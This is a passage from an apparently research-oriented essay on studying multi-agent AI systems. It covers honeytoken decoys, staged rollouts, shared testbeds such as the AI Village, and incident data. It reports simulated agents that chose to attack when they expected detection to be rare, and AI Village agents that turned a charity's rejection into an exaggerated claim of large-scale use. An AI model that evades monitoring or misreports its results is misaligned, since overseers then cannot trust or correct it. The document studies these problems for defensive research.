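Graber discusses another safeguard, the honeytoken, a decoy such as a fake password that no legitimate task would use. Any attempt to use it alerts the defenders. In one set of simulations, agents believed their answers had a 40% chance of being checked. All of them attacked when they expected to be caught at half the rate at which they could fix their records, but none did when the two rates were equal. The deterrent would weaken if agents saw others attack without consequences. These safeguards are worth using before a complete model exists, but defenders still need some knowledge of how agents behave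 to choose the limit for a circuit breaker or the number of decoys.

### Ways to narrow the gap

A staged rollout gives researchers time to observe a small population before it grows. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (2026, *Dots opens up*) that Dots, the company's always-on AI agents, need a lot of computing power and that a limited launch would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use them. OpenAI launched Dots in September, tested them with selected $20 subscribers in November and released them more widely in December (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*).

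These stages were not designed to measure effects on other people. The first users had chosen an expensive plan, and OpenAI described them as eager early adopters, so they may differ from later users. A better test would release an agent in randomly chosen cities, then compare shops, booking services and people without agents there with those in other cities. Randomising individual users would work less well, because one user's agent can affect a neighbour who has none. Even a good trial can miss effects that appear only at scale. If a service can handle 1,500 requests an hour, ten assistants each sending 20 an hour are well within its capacity, but 100 would overload it.

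Shared testbeds could reveal some of these effects earlier. SIPRI proposes secure, neutral environments where models from different companies can interact. The AI Village, a public project, now runs 27 agents for eight hours a day, up from four agents for two hours a day. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how the Village's agents offered charities a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits. One charity sent a polite rejection, which the agents recorded as evidence that the tool was useful. They later told others that the charity was using it to check more than 100 million people. A short experiment could easily have ended before the claim grew this far. But the agents usually work towards a shared goal, so the Village is a poor substitute for a market where agents act for different principals.

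A testbed can also give misleadingly precise results. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) studied a simulated market where protective rules seemed to help a great deal, and found that much of the benefit depended on the software surrounding the language models. Tests with simple scripted sellers showed that the rules increased total welfare only if sellers had a particular way of destroying it. Otherwise, the rules could only redistribute welfare or reduce it. A shared testbed therefore needs scripted controls and more than one software setup before anyone uses its results to choose a policy.

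Opening incident records to researchers would address the shortage of data most directly. Useful records must also cover agents that did no harm, as METR's timeline does. Graber needed data on the agents that never joined the attack to compare them with the attackers. A database of failures alone would show how things go wrong but not how often. Companies could replace names with codes and remove private messages while keeping the times, model versions and links between agents.

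Funders could help most by paying to repeat the same experiments whenever a major model comes out, to see which findings still hold. The evaluation software that Willis and colleagues released already supports new models and games, and Gabashvili recommends publishing results earlier and in numbered versions. Gringras and Salahshoor propose that funders pay for access to current models and require researchers to report exactly which models and settings they used. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor examined gave the date of testing.
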